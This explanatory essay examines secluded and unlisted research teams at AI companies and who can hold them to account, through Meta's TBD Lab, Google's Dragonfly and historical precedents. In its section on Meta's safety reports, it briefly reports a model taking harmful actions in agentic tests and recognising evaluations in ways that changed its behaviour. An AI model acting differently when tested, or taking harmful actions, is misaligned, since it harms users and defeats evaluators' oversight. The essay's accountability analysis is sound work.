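# Secluded and unlisted research teams at AI companies, and who can hold them to account

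## What a secluded team is, and from whom it is hidden

A secluded team is a group inside a company whose work, premises or membership is closed to most of the company's own staff. Aircraft makers and weapons programmes have used such teams since the Second World War. Some AI companies now do their most important model work in small groups whose rooms other employees cannot enter and whose documents they cannot read. At Meta, other employees reportedly cannot find the members of TBD Lab on the internal organisation chart. Companies have ordinary business reasons for working this way, but an AI model can do harm well beyond the company that trained it, and the people whose job is to catch problems early (safety testers, lawyers, directors, regulators) can only examine work they know about. How much of a secluded team's work they can examine depends on what the company has closed off, and to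 whom.

### How an AI company is organised

A large AI company usually has a research division that designs and trains models. Training means running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its numbers, called weights, until it performs well. This takes thousands of specialised chips, which an infrastructure division buys, runs and allocates. Product teams turn a finished model into a chatbot, a coding tool or a paid service for other firms. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Security staff guard the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Lawyers and privacy specialists look at where the data came from and what the company has promised its users. Staff who check others' work in this way are internal reviewers. An oversight body, normally a board of directors, sometimes with a committee or a trust beside it, has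 formal authority over the executives.

The organisation chart records who works in which team and who reports to whom. At most large firms it is a searchable directory, which staff use to find out who looks after a piece of code or whose approval a request needs. Reviewers use it too. For example, a privacy lawyer who wants to know which teams handle customer data will probably start from a list of teams. A team that isn't on the chart won't appear on any list made from it.

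### Four kinds of seclusion

A team can be "secret" in four ways. Its premises can be closed, behind a door that most staff badges do not open. Its information can be closed, usually through compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their own task needs. Some companies also use project clearance, which is permission given person by person to know about and discuss a named project; OpenAI's version is reportedly called "information tenting". The team's membership can be unlisted, so that the organisation chart does not show who is in it. Or its head can bypass normal management and report directly to the chief executive.

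A team can be secluded by its premises, its files, its place on the organisation chart or its reporting line, and each has a different effect. Consider a twelve-person team, Harbour, that is training a new model at a company of 3,000 people. If Harbour works behind a locked door, but anyone can read its documents, its members appear on the chart and its leader reports to the head of research as usual, only the premises are closed. If the team sits among everyone else and its files are locked instead, colleagues know who its members are but cannot find out what they are doing. If the files are open but the chart lists the twelve under their old teams, someone who comes across the documents can read them, but someone who looks for the team will not find it. If everything is open and everyone is listed, but Harbour's leader reports to the chief executive, nothing is secret, yet the head of research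 no longer has the standing to ask the difficult questions they would normally have asked.

Real teams tend to combine two or three of these. They are still worth separating, because people who see a locked door at least know that there is something behind it. In *Deep Secrecy*, a law article about government, David Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep when they have no idea there is anything to know. An employee can ask about a closed meeting on her performance if she hears that her boss held one, but not if she never learns of it, however alert she is. Locked rooms and files mostly make shallow secrets, while unlisted membership moves a team towards deep secrecy. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, and measures it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn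 it.

### Hidden from whom

Inside a company, the kinds of people who know a secret matter a good deal. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. Telling several Justice Department lawyers would barely increase the number of people who know, but it would change the plot's prospects, because the lawyers' first duty is to enforce the law. They would probably object, and if they lost the argument, they might take it to other officials.

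Internal reviewers are a company's equivalent of those lawyers. If a company hides a team from them, it loses a check that they are employed to make. Hiding the team from ordinary colleagues usually does less harm, though it leads to duplicated effort, resentment and missed criticism. A colleague in another team may well spot a danger, but only by luck, since nobody has asked them to look.

Directors seldom inspect work themselves and rely on what executives and reviewers tell them. A team that reviewers cannot see is therefore already partly hidden from the board, possibly without anyone having decided to deceive the directors. The board cannot use its powers to stop or delay a project that nobody has mentioned to it.

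The outside world includes regulators, customers, investors, journalists and outside evaluators (organisations such as METR that test a company's models or examine its practices). Every company keeps unreleased work from its rivals, and there is nothing sinister in that. Secrecy becomes more serious when internal checks are also missing, or when the company uses a model internally and never releases it, because outsiders then have no product to examine.

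A team hidden from one of these audiences may or may not be hidden from the others. The board can know a team well even when employees working nearby know nothing about it, and in that case the seclusion is mainly a management choice. It is also possible for many employees to talk about a project that the directors have never heard of.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability more narrowly than most people do, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without possible consequences, he argues, the actor is only volunteering information. He also argues that transparency is not enough, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. The forum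 need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen, for example, can expose waste and suggest improvements, but they usually leave it to parliament to apply pressure. Similarly, most internal reviewers can rarely punish anyone, but they can take a finding to someone who can.

Bovens wrote about the European Union and Pozen about the American state. Citizens have a claim on their government that the public does not have on a private firm. The scheme fits best inside the company, where the board has authority over the executives.

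Suppose the board of Harbour's company has a safety committee with the right to see any test result and halt any release. If the committee knows that Harbour exists and the executives refuse to hand over its results, the first step, informing the forum, has gone badly, but the committee can still ask why, draw conclusions from the refusal and act on them. If the committee does not know that Harbour exists, the first step never begins, and the committee has nothing to question or judge, although it formally keeps all its powers. Worse, the account it does receive looks complete. The chief executive can present results for every model the committee has heard of, answer each question truthfully and leave with its approval.

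Companies could fix this without giving up much secrecy. Pozen argues that governments can make secrets shallower without revealing their contents, and the same should be true of companies. A board that had a list of all model projects, with one line on each, could at least ask about them.

### Why companies do it

The usual reasons for secluding a team are theft, leaks, poaching, speed and freedom from bureaucracy, and they justify different measures. Fear of theft supports restricting access to files and rooms, because a thief can copy weights like any other file and a good training method may be short enough to memorise. Fear of leaks supports much the same measures. Fear of poaching supports unlisted membership, because a directory entry naming the twelve people who build the best model would show a rival's recruiters whom to approach. Speed and freedom from bureaucracy are reasons to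 keep a team small and its reporting line short, but neither requires secrecy. None of the five is much of a reason to hide a team from the board or from a few reviewers with clearance, though this can happen because any extra reader might leak the work and any reviewer might delay it.

Lockheed's Skunk Works is the classic example of a team secluded for speed. In June 1943 the US Army asked the company for a jet fighter. Lockheed engineer Kelly Johnson picked a small team, put it in a rented circus tent because the factory had no space, and forbade its members to discuss the project with anyone else. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, the team designed and built the XP-80 in 143 days, a week less than the army allowed, and the formal contract arrived four months after work began.

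Johnson's team was closed to most of Lockheed but open to the military customer that was paying for it. Under his working rules, which the company publishes as *Kelly's 14 Rules*, the manager has "practically complete control" and reports to a division president or higher. The rules restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10% and 25% of the normal figure. They call for few reports and less duplicate inspection, but they also require a monthly cost review and close daily contact with the military's own project office.

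It was less open to safety inspectors. By the late 1980s, workers at the Burbank plant where Lockheed was building the F-117A stealth fighter were blaming the plane's materials for rashes, memory loss and cancer. The Los Angeles Times article *OSHA Finds Safety Violations at Secret Lockheed Facility* reported their complaint that the company had turned away inspectors from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, who lacked security clearance. Some workers said they had been afraid to describe their work to their own doctors. According to the paper's *Executive at Lockheed Rejects Danger Claims*, John Brizendine, a Lockheed division president, replied that health and security did not conflict, since employees could show a doctor data sheets on the chemicals.

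OSHA later alleged 440 violations, including 251 wilful failures to record injuries and illnesses and 88 to warn workers about hazards, according to the newspaper's *$1.5-Million Fine Against Lockheed Urged by OSHA*. Lockheed agreed to pay the fine, then the highest for health and safety violations in California, according to *Lockheed Hit With New List of Workplace Violations*. It is hard to say how much of this was due to secrecy, since a plant with about 14,000 employees could have kept poor records even if it had not been building a stealth fighter. OSHA did not try to establish whether the work had made anyone ill. Lockheed settled with 624 workers in 1992 and denied wrongdoing.

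The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, is the precedent for compartmentalisation. Its security regulations limited each person to the information their job required, and called for small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, managers split up factory blueprints, and even orders for raw materials, so that nobody could guess their purpose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called the policy "the very heart of security" and thought it made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia, so senior scientists there talked fairly freely, but only "inside the fence", as the Nuclear Museum puts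 it.

Many of the scientists thought Groves was wrong about efficiency. Leo Szilard, an embittered participant, told Congress after the war that without compartmentalization the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, though this was a guess. James Franck, a more forgiving critic, conceded that the army had to be strict but still spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

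In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes taking over a group of young technicians who were feeding numbers into calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what the work was for, they finished nine in the next three months. He attributes all of the improvement to the explanation, but having a new boss and running several problems at once probably helped too.

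Feynman's other story is about safety. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating uranium for the bomb, but its staff did not know how a chain reaction worked. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist, saw them wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. The army knew how much uranium a bomb needed and believed the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at splitting uranium, so a small fraction of that amount, in solution, could start a lethal reaction. Officers wanted Feynman to give Oak Ridge the safety rules without the physics. He refused, saying that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and a colonel relented after thinking for five minutes.

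Despite all this, the project leaked. It generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Counterintelligence agents learned of the Soviet spying at Los Alamos only after the war. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites common estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord also notes that Soviet scientists inferred that there was an American bomb programme when the names of prominent physicists stopped appearing in the journals, a risk for any team that tries to hide its members from public view.

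The secrecy held up much better against Congress. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was chairing an inquiry into war spending, came across a suspicious plant in Washington state and asked its managers to testify. According to History.com's *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009), the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, telephoned Truman and asked him to leave the plant alone. Truman didn't get his full briefing until 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

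A few congressional leaders had learned of the project in 1944, because it needed at least $600 million for the coming year, too much to keep hiding in the army's budget. Most members voted for the money on trust, but Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the appropriations committee, had heard rumours of waste. Early in 1945 he demanded to see the sites before he approved any more funds. Stimson and one of Engel's committee colleagues talked him out of objecting on the floor of the House in exchange for a promised visit, and in May Engel and four other members spent two days inspecting Oak Ridge.

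## Meta's TBD Lab

Meta never kept the existence of TBD Lab secret. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, talked about it on podcasts within weeks of setting it up. But Meta restricted access to the lab's room and work and, according to one newspaper, to the list of its members.

### How the lab began

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, then its newest language models, to a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg started asking for advice. One of the people he called was Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old co-founder of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. The two men told the story on a podcast in October 2026, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts it. Two days after the call, Wang sent a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first point, as Zuckerberg remembers it, was that "talent density is the thing that matters" and Meta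 did not need many people. The second was to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the direction Llama 4 had taken and was prepared to rebuild the team.

In June Meta put a reported $14.3 billion into Scale AI and announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang left Scale AI to lead it as Meta's chief AI officer. In August Meta reorganised again, splitting its AI staff into four teams. One team took AI products, another infrastructure and a third longer-term projects, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The fourth, TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), got many of the expensive new recruits and the job of building the main models.

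The lab still needed the infrastructure team for its chips and the product team to get its models to users, so some people outside the lab must have known a good deal about its plans.

### What is closed, and on whose word

Meta seems to have begun by secluding the whole division. While Superintelligence Labs was still moving in, The Information reported that the division's staff needed badges with special privileges to get through two layers of security to an area near the executives at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California.

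The fullest account of TBD Lab itself is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *Meta's elite AI unit sparks tension with old guard* (Bobrowsky, Hagey and Jin, 2025). Citing "people familiar with the matter", the article reported that the lab's members sat near Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that required special badge access. It also said that the team's work was closely guarded and that the internal organisation chart did not show its members' names, although it showed others in the organisation. The article gave no separate source for the chart, so this detail presumably came from the same unnamed people.

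That month the journalist Alex Heath walked through the lab during a visit to the headquarters, which he describes in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, an issue of his newsletter Sources. He called the earlier reports accurate and confirmed firsthand that the unit sat next to Zuckerberg's desk and that people needed privileged badges to get in. He saw Wang, two other senior recruits, a couple of dozen researchers, and some whiteboards he couldn't decipher. He did not mention the chart, which he could not have checked by walking through the lab, so the claim about hidden names rests on the Journal's report.

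A missing name also hides less than it might seem to. Any Meta employee who read the news knew that the lab existed, roughly where it was and who ran it, so in Pozen's terms this was a shallow secret. The board almost certainly knew about it too. A missing name most affects people who need to find a particular person. A privacy lawyer who wanted to know which researcher had put together a training dataset could not look that person up and would probably have to ask Wang or one of his deputies, so the lab would choose who answered.

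When the AI researchers Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left Meta in 2025, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that neither had ever joined the core TBD Lab. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the list of members is hidden. If the Journal was right about the chart, most Meta employees could not have confirmed it either.

### Zuckerberg's reasons, and some he did not give

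Zuckerberg explained the lab's design in several interviews that September. He compared the work to "a group science project" and told Heath that he wanted the smallest group of people who could "fit the whole thing in their heads at once". Few people can do that, he said, so each place on the team is valuable. He wanted few layers of management because technical skills start to fade soon after someone becomes a manager. He had also stopped setting deadlines because he thought the researchers would put enough pressure on themselves.

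His other reason was computing power. Zuckerberg wanted Meta to have far more of it per researcher than any other lab, and believed it already did. A company can raise this figure by buying chips or by having fewer researchers. With 100,000 chips for research, a team of 1,000 would have 100 per researcher, while a team of 50 would have 2,000. Adding one person to the team of 50 would reduce everyone else's share by about 40 chips, so the new researcher would need to be very good to justify the hire.

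These are all fairly good reasons to keep a team small, although putting stars together has limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, which found that results got marginally worse once a team had too many high performers, though analysing shares is a rather different job from training a model. But none of Zuckerberg's reasons justifies hiding who is in the team.

Fear of poaching explains the missing names much better. Zuckerberg knew how useful a list of good researchers was, since he had spent a lot of time that year meeting them himself. Meta had hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and rivals could recruit from Meta in the same way. One member of the lab, Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI after less than a month. Still, hiding the names gives only limited protection, because rivals had employed many of these people until very recently and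 already knew who they were.

Another possible motive is to protect the lab from the rest of Meta. In December 2025, Tan reported in the New York Times article *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep the group away from the company's bureaucracy, according to two people with knowledge of the matter. The separate room fits this motive, since product managers can't bring requests to researchers' desks if they can't get in. The missing names also serve this purpose, because other employees can't send requests to researchers they can't identify, or easily work out which colleagues earn many times their own salary.

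Meta most likely hides the names to prevent poaching and gives the team a separate room to free it from bureaucracy, though fear of leaks would also justify the badges. Only the bureaucracy explanation is supported by any sources, and those are unnamed.

### Raises, quarrels and job cuts

The new lab soon caused trouble inside the company. Bobrowsky and colleagues reported that existing employees were competing for places in the reorganised AI division, or asking for raises because their new colleagues were paid so much. At least one person received a grant worth millions of dollars and left anyway, believing the newcomers were making several times more. Some of the recruits had already left for other AI companies. Laszlo Bock, a former head of personnel at Google, told the Journal that a company that brings in stars without preparing its culture for them will lose many of them and waste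 the money.

Most of this would have happened even if the lab had not been secluded, because people resent colleagues who earn far more than they do, wherever those colleagues sit. Seclusion probably made it worse, though, because other employees could see that they were excluded. Hiding the names may have made it harder to compare salaries, but it can't have helped much once newspapers reported the size of the pay packages.

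By December the friction had reached Meta's top executives. Tan described an "us-versus-them" mentality between Wang's team and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants. The team reportedly disagreed with Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, over data, goals and budget. Meta disputed some of this. Such arguments are normal when one team takes a large share of a company's money. They suggest that even executives this senior could not simply tell the lab what to do, though they do not show that anyone was trying to check its work for safety. The lab's members answered to Wang and, above him, to Zuckerberg, whose shares give him control of the company.

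On 22 October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs but none in TBD Lab, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Wang told staff in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would carry more of the load. He had given Zuckerberg much the same advice in April.

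Some of the lost conversations would have been unnecessary meetings, but others may have been the only occasion on which someone from another team asked an awkward question. Public accounts do not show how many of the 600 jobs involved reviewing others' work. The remaining staff had also learned that TBD Lab was the safest place in the division, which must have increased competition to join it.

### The Muse models and the lab in late 2026

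Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the first of a family of models from Superintelligence Labs. Muse, an AI agent that handles personal tasks, followed in the United States on 8 September and soon became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the division's models that Meta calls frontier-class.

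By Meta's own measure, the overhaul worked, but it is much harder to tell how much the seclusion contributed. Meta had also hired some of the best-paid researchers in the industry and rebuilt its training systems, and according to Witman it expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. A lab with the same people and chips might have done just as well without the seclusion.

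People have continued to come and go. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) quotes a single unnamed source as saying that Metz, a prominent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, joined Superintelligence Labs in August 2026. Two weeks later Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the industry, was leaving. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), also relying on one unnamed person, reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse. If so, the lab kept him while it needed him most, but unlisted membership did not keep him permanently, and he was too well known to be hidden by being left off a chart.

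Albergotti placed Tulloch in "Meta's TBD lab" and called it the centre of Zuckerberg's AI strategy, so the lab still had its name and its importance in September 2026. It is less certain whether the lab still has its own locked area. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the announcement of the October model, credits the work of "teams across Meta", which could mean that the lab now works more closely with the rest of the company, or could just be a courtesy. No published report since September 2025 has established whether the members' names are still missing from the organisation chart. The Journal described the chart as it was that month, and Meta could easily have restored the names since then.

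### Who reviews the lab's models

Meta has published far more about how it tests the Muse models than about who works on them. On the day it released Muse Spark, it announced a new version of its safety policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and promised reports on its test results, the reasons for its release decisions and any shortcomings it found. The published report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April, twenty days after the release.

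Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers three kinds of catastrophe: chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Staff first predict what a new model will be able to do by comparing it with similar ones, then test it, usually in a version without safeguards. Based on those tests, the chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower, and this rating determines which safeguards the model needs. Once the safeguards are in place, the research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". Under one passage of the policy, the chief AI officer or the director can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but under another, every release needs the chief AI officer's approval.

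In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards as a high chemical and biological risk, partly because it did much better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring of users, and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. In a test of models acting as agents, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, compared with 0% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models Meta also tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta followed up and found that this recognition had some effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

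A company using seclusion to hide bad results would not have published these. At least some reviewers and an outside organisation could evidently examine the model and report findings unflattering to Meta. But people can examine a model thoroughly without seeing much of the team that made it. From Apollo's results, a reader can learn how Muse Spark behaved under test, but very little about what TBD Lab's researchers argued about, tried and abandoned while making it.

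Meta has published nothing that settles whether the internal reviewers worked inside TBD Lab or outside it. Superintelligence Labs' preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team ("red-teaming" means attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and an AI security team wrote the report. The preparedness team clearly belongs to Wang's division, but its members may sit in TBD Lab or in one of the division's other teams, with or without badge access to the lab. The reviewers did get the model early. Meta describes regular evaluations of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and of a version with no alignment training. That is much better access than reviewers have when they first see a model the week before its release.

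The legal, policy, risk and compliance departments probably worked from outside the lab, since Meta says that the chief AI officer and the director "coordinated regularly" with them "through designated communication channels". The process ended with sign-off on the risk ratings, which is a real power if the people who hold it can refuse. It matters considerably whether these departments read the lab's own documents or only what the two decision-makers chose to send them, but the report does not make this clear.

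Meta keeps a central inventory of its models' weights, which could make up for a gap in the organisation chart. The inventory covers models from the start of their life until after their release, and Meta has procedures for finding any that nobody has registered. Its purpose is to prevent theft and tampering, but a reviewer with access could start with the models and trace them to the people behind them, without the chart. If the board or the reviewers can see the inventory, it is close to the list of projects a board would need, but Meta has not published who has access.

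Wang's publicly known roles create a more serious weakness. He leads TBD Lab, and as chief AI officer he also oversees the whole evaluation of its models, supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, helps set the risk rating and approves the release. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires one party to give an account and another to judge it, but Wang has both roles in these decisions. He also has strong reasons to want a release. At the end of 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside several times to warn that the consequences for the company would be terrible if the next model was bad. "This model has to work," she told him, as he recalled on the podcast. She meant that the model had to be good, which perhaps included being safe, but a delay would not have been welcome.

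One advantage of this arrangement is that a person with authority over both the researchers and the safety staff can stop a training run without negotiating with another department. Meta also commits the chief AI officer to giving the director enough people, money and computing power, and it helps that he has the authority to provide them in a company where everyone wants more chips. No public evidence shows Wang overruling a reviewer, but if he did, the first people to know would work for him.

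Meta also has an internal governance function that periodically reviews its risk management and a board that oversees compliance. Either could step in, but the policy gives the board no specific part in deciding whether to release a model. The policy also describes a complaints procedure, still in development when Meta published it, that will let employees report breaches confidentially or anonymously. Every report will go to the internal governance function, the director and the chief AI officer. Wang would therefore receive any complaint that a TBD Lab researcher made about him, and in a lab reported to have about fifty members, he might well guess who wrote it. The governance function would also have a copy, so the complaint could not simply disappear.

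The later reports are less informative about who decided what. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June, has the same authoring teams as the first report. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published in July, no longer lists the decision-makers' job titles in its governance section and refers readers to the policy instead. Muse Spark 1.1 was more capable, outside developers could build it into their own products, and Meta could not rule out that it posed a high cyber risk without safeguards. Meta probably shortened the section to avoid repetition, since much of the report refers back to the April one, but readers cannot learn from it which departments signed off on the riskier model.

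*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) set out the safety design of September's Muse agent. Sheasha is an engineer and a vice-president in Superintelligence Labs, so the public explanation again came from inside the division. With Muse Wonder in October, Meta published a model card, a summary of the model's tests and risks. In it, Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk with them as moderate or lower. Users already had the model when Meta promised that a full report with further safety evaluations would be available "soon", as quoted in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026).

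Ten days before that release, Meta parted with a group of safety specialists it had hired in June from Virtue AI, a start-up that had done work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. A Meta spokesperson quoted in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and attributed this to clashing work styles. He added that Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety. The arrangement lasted only four months, but there is no public sign that the specialists had asked for access to TBD Lab or been refused it.

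All of these reports concern models that Meta released. For models it uses only internally, Meta promises to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe and to give "relevant authorities" a summary where appropriate. It does not promise to publish anything, so the public might never learn that such a model existed or who had reviewed it.

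## Google's Dragonfly project and the reviewers it left out

Nobody who reviewed TBD Lab's models has said publicly what the job was like. The best account of reviewers at work on a secluded project is an older one, from Google. In 2017 and 2018, a few hundred Google employees secretly built Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would comply with government censorship. They were building a consumer product, not doing AI research, but the engineer who wrote the privacy review later spoke on the record, Google answered him publicly, and its executives had to discuss the project in Congress.

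Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then closed it, citing censorship and the hacking of activists' Gmail accounts. Dragonfly was a phone app that would return nothing for blacklisted terms such as "human rights" and "Nobel Prize". It would also link people's searches to their phone numbers and track their location. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the news site The Intercept, whose sources inside Google were mostly unnamed.

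### Who knew, and who decided

Google had about 88,000 employees at the time. Only a few hundred of them knew about Dragonfly, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), the fullest account of the project. The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* put the number who had worked on it at about 300, or roughly one employee in 290. An engineer who searched Google's internal networks counted at least 215 people who seemed to be working on it full time. Dragonfly was several times the reported size of TBD Lab but much better hidden, because most Google employees did not know it existed, whereas Meta's employees knew about TBD Lab even though they could not enter it.

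Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, controlled the discussions and the documents. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer with 14 years at the company, told The Intercept that Beaumont kept the project's teams apart and discouraged them from talking to each other, even about technical matters, except through his own staff. Zunger called this "highly unusual" and said Google normally had "open and regular communication within a project", even on very confidential work. Three sources said managers had threatened to dismiss people who broke the confidentiality rules, and two said leaders avoided taking notes in high-level meetings.

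The secrecy may have extended to the board. Beaumont reportedly told the team that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder and a director of its parent company, Alphabet, wanted to return to China and would obey local laws. Staff were not allowed to raise this with Brin or the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Brin told employees in August 2018 that he had not known about Dragonfly until the press reported it. Two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views to reassure them. Pichai, by contrast, had discussed the plan since 2016 and strongly supported it.

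Companies often guard a product before launch, and Google was also negotiating with Beijing. One vice-president told an employee that the secrecy was meant to prevent an outside leak. A current employee gave The Intercept a different reason: "Their biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations." Beaumont did not respond to the site's questions.

### The privacy review

Google's legal, privacy and security teams had to review every new product before launch. Privacy staff were also supposed to review any analysis of people's search queries, whether or not a launch was near.

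Zunger got the job of writing Dragonfly's privacy review in January 2017. At a meeting the next month, executives explained that the system would depend on a Chinese partner whose data centres would probably be in Beijing or Shanghai, where the authorities could easily access people's search records. Zunger warned that users who searched for banned information might be interrogated or detained. According to him and three unnamed colleagues, Beaumont did not think this was a reason to change the plan.

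At another meeting, Beaumont heard that the reviewers planned to ask ordinary privacy review questions: whether the system could resist hackers, whether users would control their own data, and whether the design might lead people to reveal things about themselves by accident. "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," Beaumont replied, as Zunger remembers it. Zunger says Beaumont wanted a "pro forma" review in which the reviewers deferred to his own view of the product.

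The six to eight reviewers carried on and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that Google would have to operate as part of China's system of policing and surveillance. In China, the company would find it difficult or impossible to fight a government demand in court, refuse to build a surveillance tool or tell users what was happening to their data, all of which it could do in Europe or America.

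Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting kept being postponed. It took place in late June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team, so they missed it. Zunger thought they had been left out deliberately. He had already decided to leave for a start-up, and he does not know what happened to the report.

Google (2018) replied that Dragonfly was exploratory and that the company had consulted "many privacy and security engineers", as it does on any project. It said that a launch would need a full, final privacy review, a stage the project had never reached, and that "we never short circuit the process". Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy who had worked on Dragonfly, wrote that her experience had been positive and that she "saw no sidelining whatsoever". Her comment appears in MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from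 Dragonfly China project, report says*, a copy of a CNET article. Another executive, Caesar Sengupta, also denied any sidelining. Gallagher (2018) pointed out in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* that Sengupta did not mention that he had helped to lead the project.

Adkins's account is the hardest of these to dismiss because she was a reviewer herself and spoke on the record. She may have worked on Dragonfly at a different time from Zunger, or had better luck with its managers. Google's statement could also be true without contradicting Zunger, since the company could have consulted many engineers and still left him, who wrote the critical report, out of the key meeting. Google did not explain why he had not been told.

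### The search data nobody mentioned

The second allegation concerns Dragonfly's use of search data from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. The site's search box passed queries on to Baidu, the country's leading search engine. According to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018), Dragonfly engineers obtained large sets of these queries and used them to see which sites Google would show to people in China. They then checked which of those sites the government blocked, and built a blacklist of thousands of sites.

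Dragonfly's engineers used data from 265.com without telling Google's privacy team, whose members found out when The Intercept published a story about the site in August 2018. The privacy staff were "really pissed", one source said, and confronted the executives in charge. After several discussions, managers told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers switched to queries typed by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people search for in China. Several groups moved to projects for other countries, and work on Dragonfly effectively ended.

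This account rests on two unnamed Google sources, and Google did not respond to the site's request for comment. The company had earlier given an assurance about a final review before launch, but a reviewer's objection a year later could not have restored the privacy of the people whose searches the engineers had already used.

### The leak and the protests

Dragonfly became public on 1 August 2018, when The Intercept described it using confidential documents and a source who objected to helping a government censor its people. According to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018), managers responded by cutting off access to documents about the project, then began restoring access one document at a time. An employee who had been asked to work on Dragonfly wrote on an internal forum that a vice-president had refused to explain the project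 without a verbal promise of secrecy.

Employees could investigate Dragonfly themselves because most of Google's source code was open to all its engineers and some parts of the project were not properly hidden. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, later described in The Intercept how he and his colleagues found a blacklist that included "human rights", and code that would show only Chinese air-quality figures from an unnamed source in Beijing. Poulson resigned after a month without a satisfactory answer and sent the company six pages of objections.

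Another engineer, who had been asked to work on Dragonfly, counted 215 full-time staff in the memo. The engineer objected to the censorship but hated "the culture of secrecy" even more. According to the memo, Dragonfly's engineers had rushed to hide their code after the leak. The Intercept reported in September 2018 that Google's human resources department had emailed people who had opened or saved the memo and ordered them to delete it. The emails contained trackers that showed when each recipient had read them. Google did not comment.

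About 1,000 employees signed a letter asking for openness about the project and an ethics review process that included ordinary staff. In November more than 300 signed a second letter, published with Amnesty International, calling on Google to cancel the project. In it, Google employees (2018) said they opposed "technologies that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable", in China or anywhere else. A handful of people reportedly resigned. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, proposed a strike and offered to match donations to a support fund up to $100,000. She said she raised that amount in three hours.

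### What executives told Congress

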